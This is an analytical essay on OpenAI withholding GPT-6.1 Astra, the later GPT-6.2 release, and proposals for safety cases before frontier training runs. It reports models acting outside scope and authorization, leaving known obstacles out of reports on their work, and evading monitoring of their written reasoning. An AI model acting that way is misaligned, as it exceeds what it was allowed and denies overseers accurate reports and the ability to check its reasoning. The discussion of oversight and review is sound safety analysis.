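In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company based the decision on its own assessment of the model's behaviour. It required evidence that the model was fit for release, rather than evidence that a user had been harmed. Nobody will ever settle whether withholding the model prevented anything.

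GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released, and thezvi quotes the main results. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that it was easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and adjusted its refusals in response. It was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

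These results are uncomfortable because poor reporting to users was one of the stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been better in this respect, but the quoted results don't compare the two models on it. OpenAI did tighten access to the versions with fewer restrictions, and as a further protection it now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection.

"About as safe as the last one" is also a weak standard when the last one had been in use for less than three months. thezvi objects that a more capable model with the same scores is less safe, since its mistakes can do more damage and it can more easily recognize tests. A series of small exceptions could lower the standard further without any single decision looking reckless. But a developer can at least check a relative standard, and comparing two models on the same test removes some of the errors that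 affect both.

These judgements happen in a competitive market. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. With this much money at stake, it matters who has to be convinced, though none of this shows that money decided anything.

### Safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" but concedes that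 it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

This proposal drew more support from the events of the summer than from any test score, because those events had shown that a model can do damage before its release. Earlier rules mostly required evidence before release, whereas this one requires the training team to make its case before training continues.

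*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in it, writes a dissenting report and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already introduced and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public.

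A safety case can't turn an untestable claim into a tested one. The argument will still include a claim such as "a model that behaves well in these simulations will behave well in use", but the claim is written down, where critics can find it.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed something similar two years earlier. Developers would publish each assumption behind their tests, for example that the testers have thought of every important route to harm, or that a model that fails the practice task would also fail the dangerous one. Outside experts would review the developers' reasons for each assumption, and development would stop if those reasons were inadequate.

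One objection is that this amounts to a ban. Barnett and Thiergart say that several of the assumptions can't currently be justified for models that act on their own, so even a careful, honest developer would fail the review. They would answer that a company should not build what it can't show to be safe. People who expect harms to be gradual and correctable will find that standard far too strict, because few technologies could have met it in their early years.

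The two proposals also differ over who reads the case. Under OpenAI's, a colleague writes the dissenting report. The company's internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors are to have enough access to check them, but the veto belongs to the people who run the company's own research and safety work. In medicine, a company gathers the evidence and the FDA decides whether it is enough.
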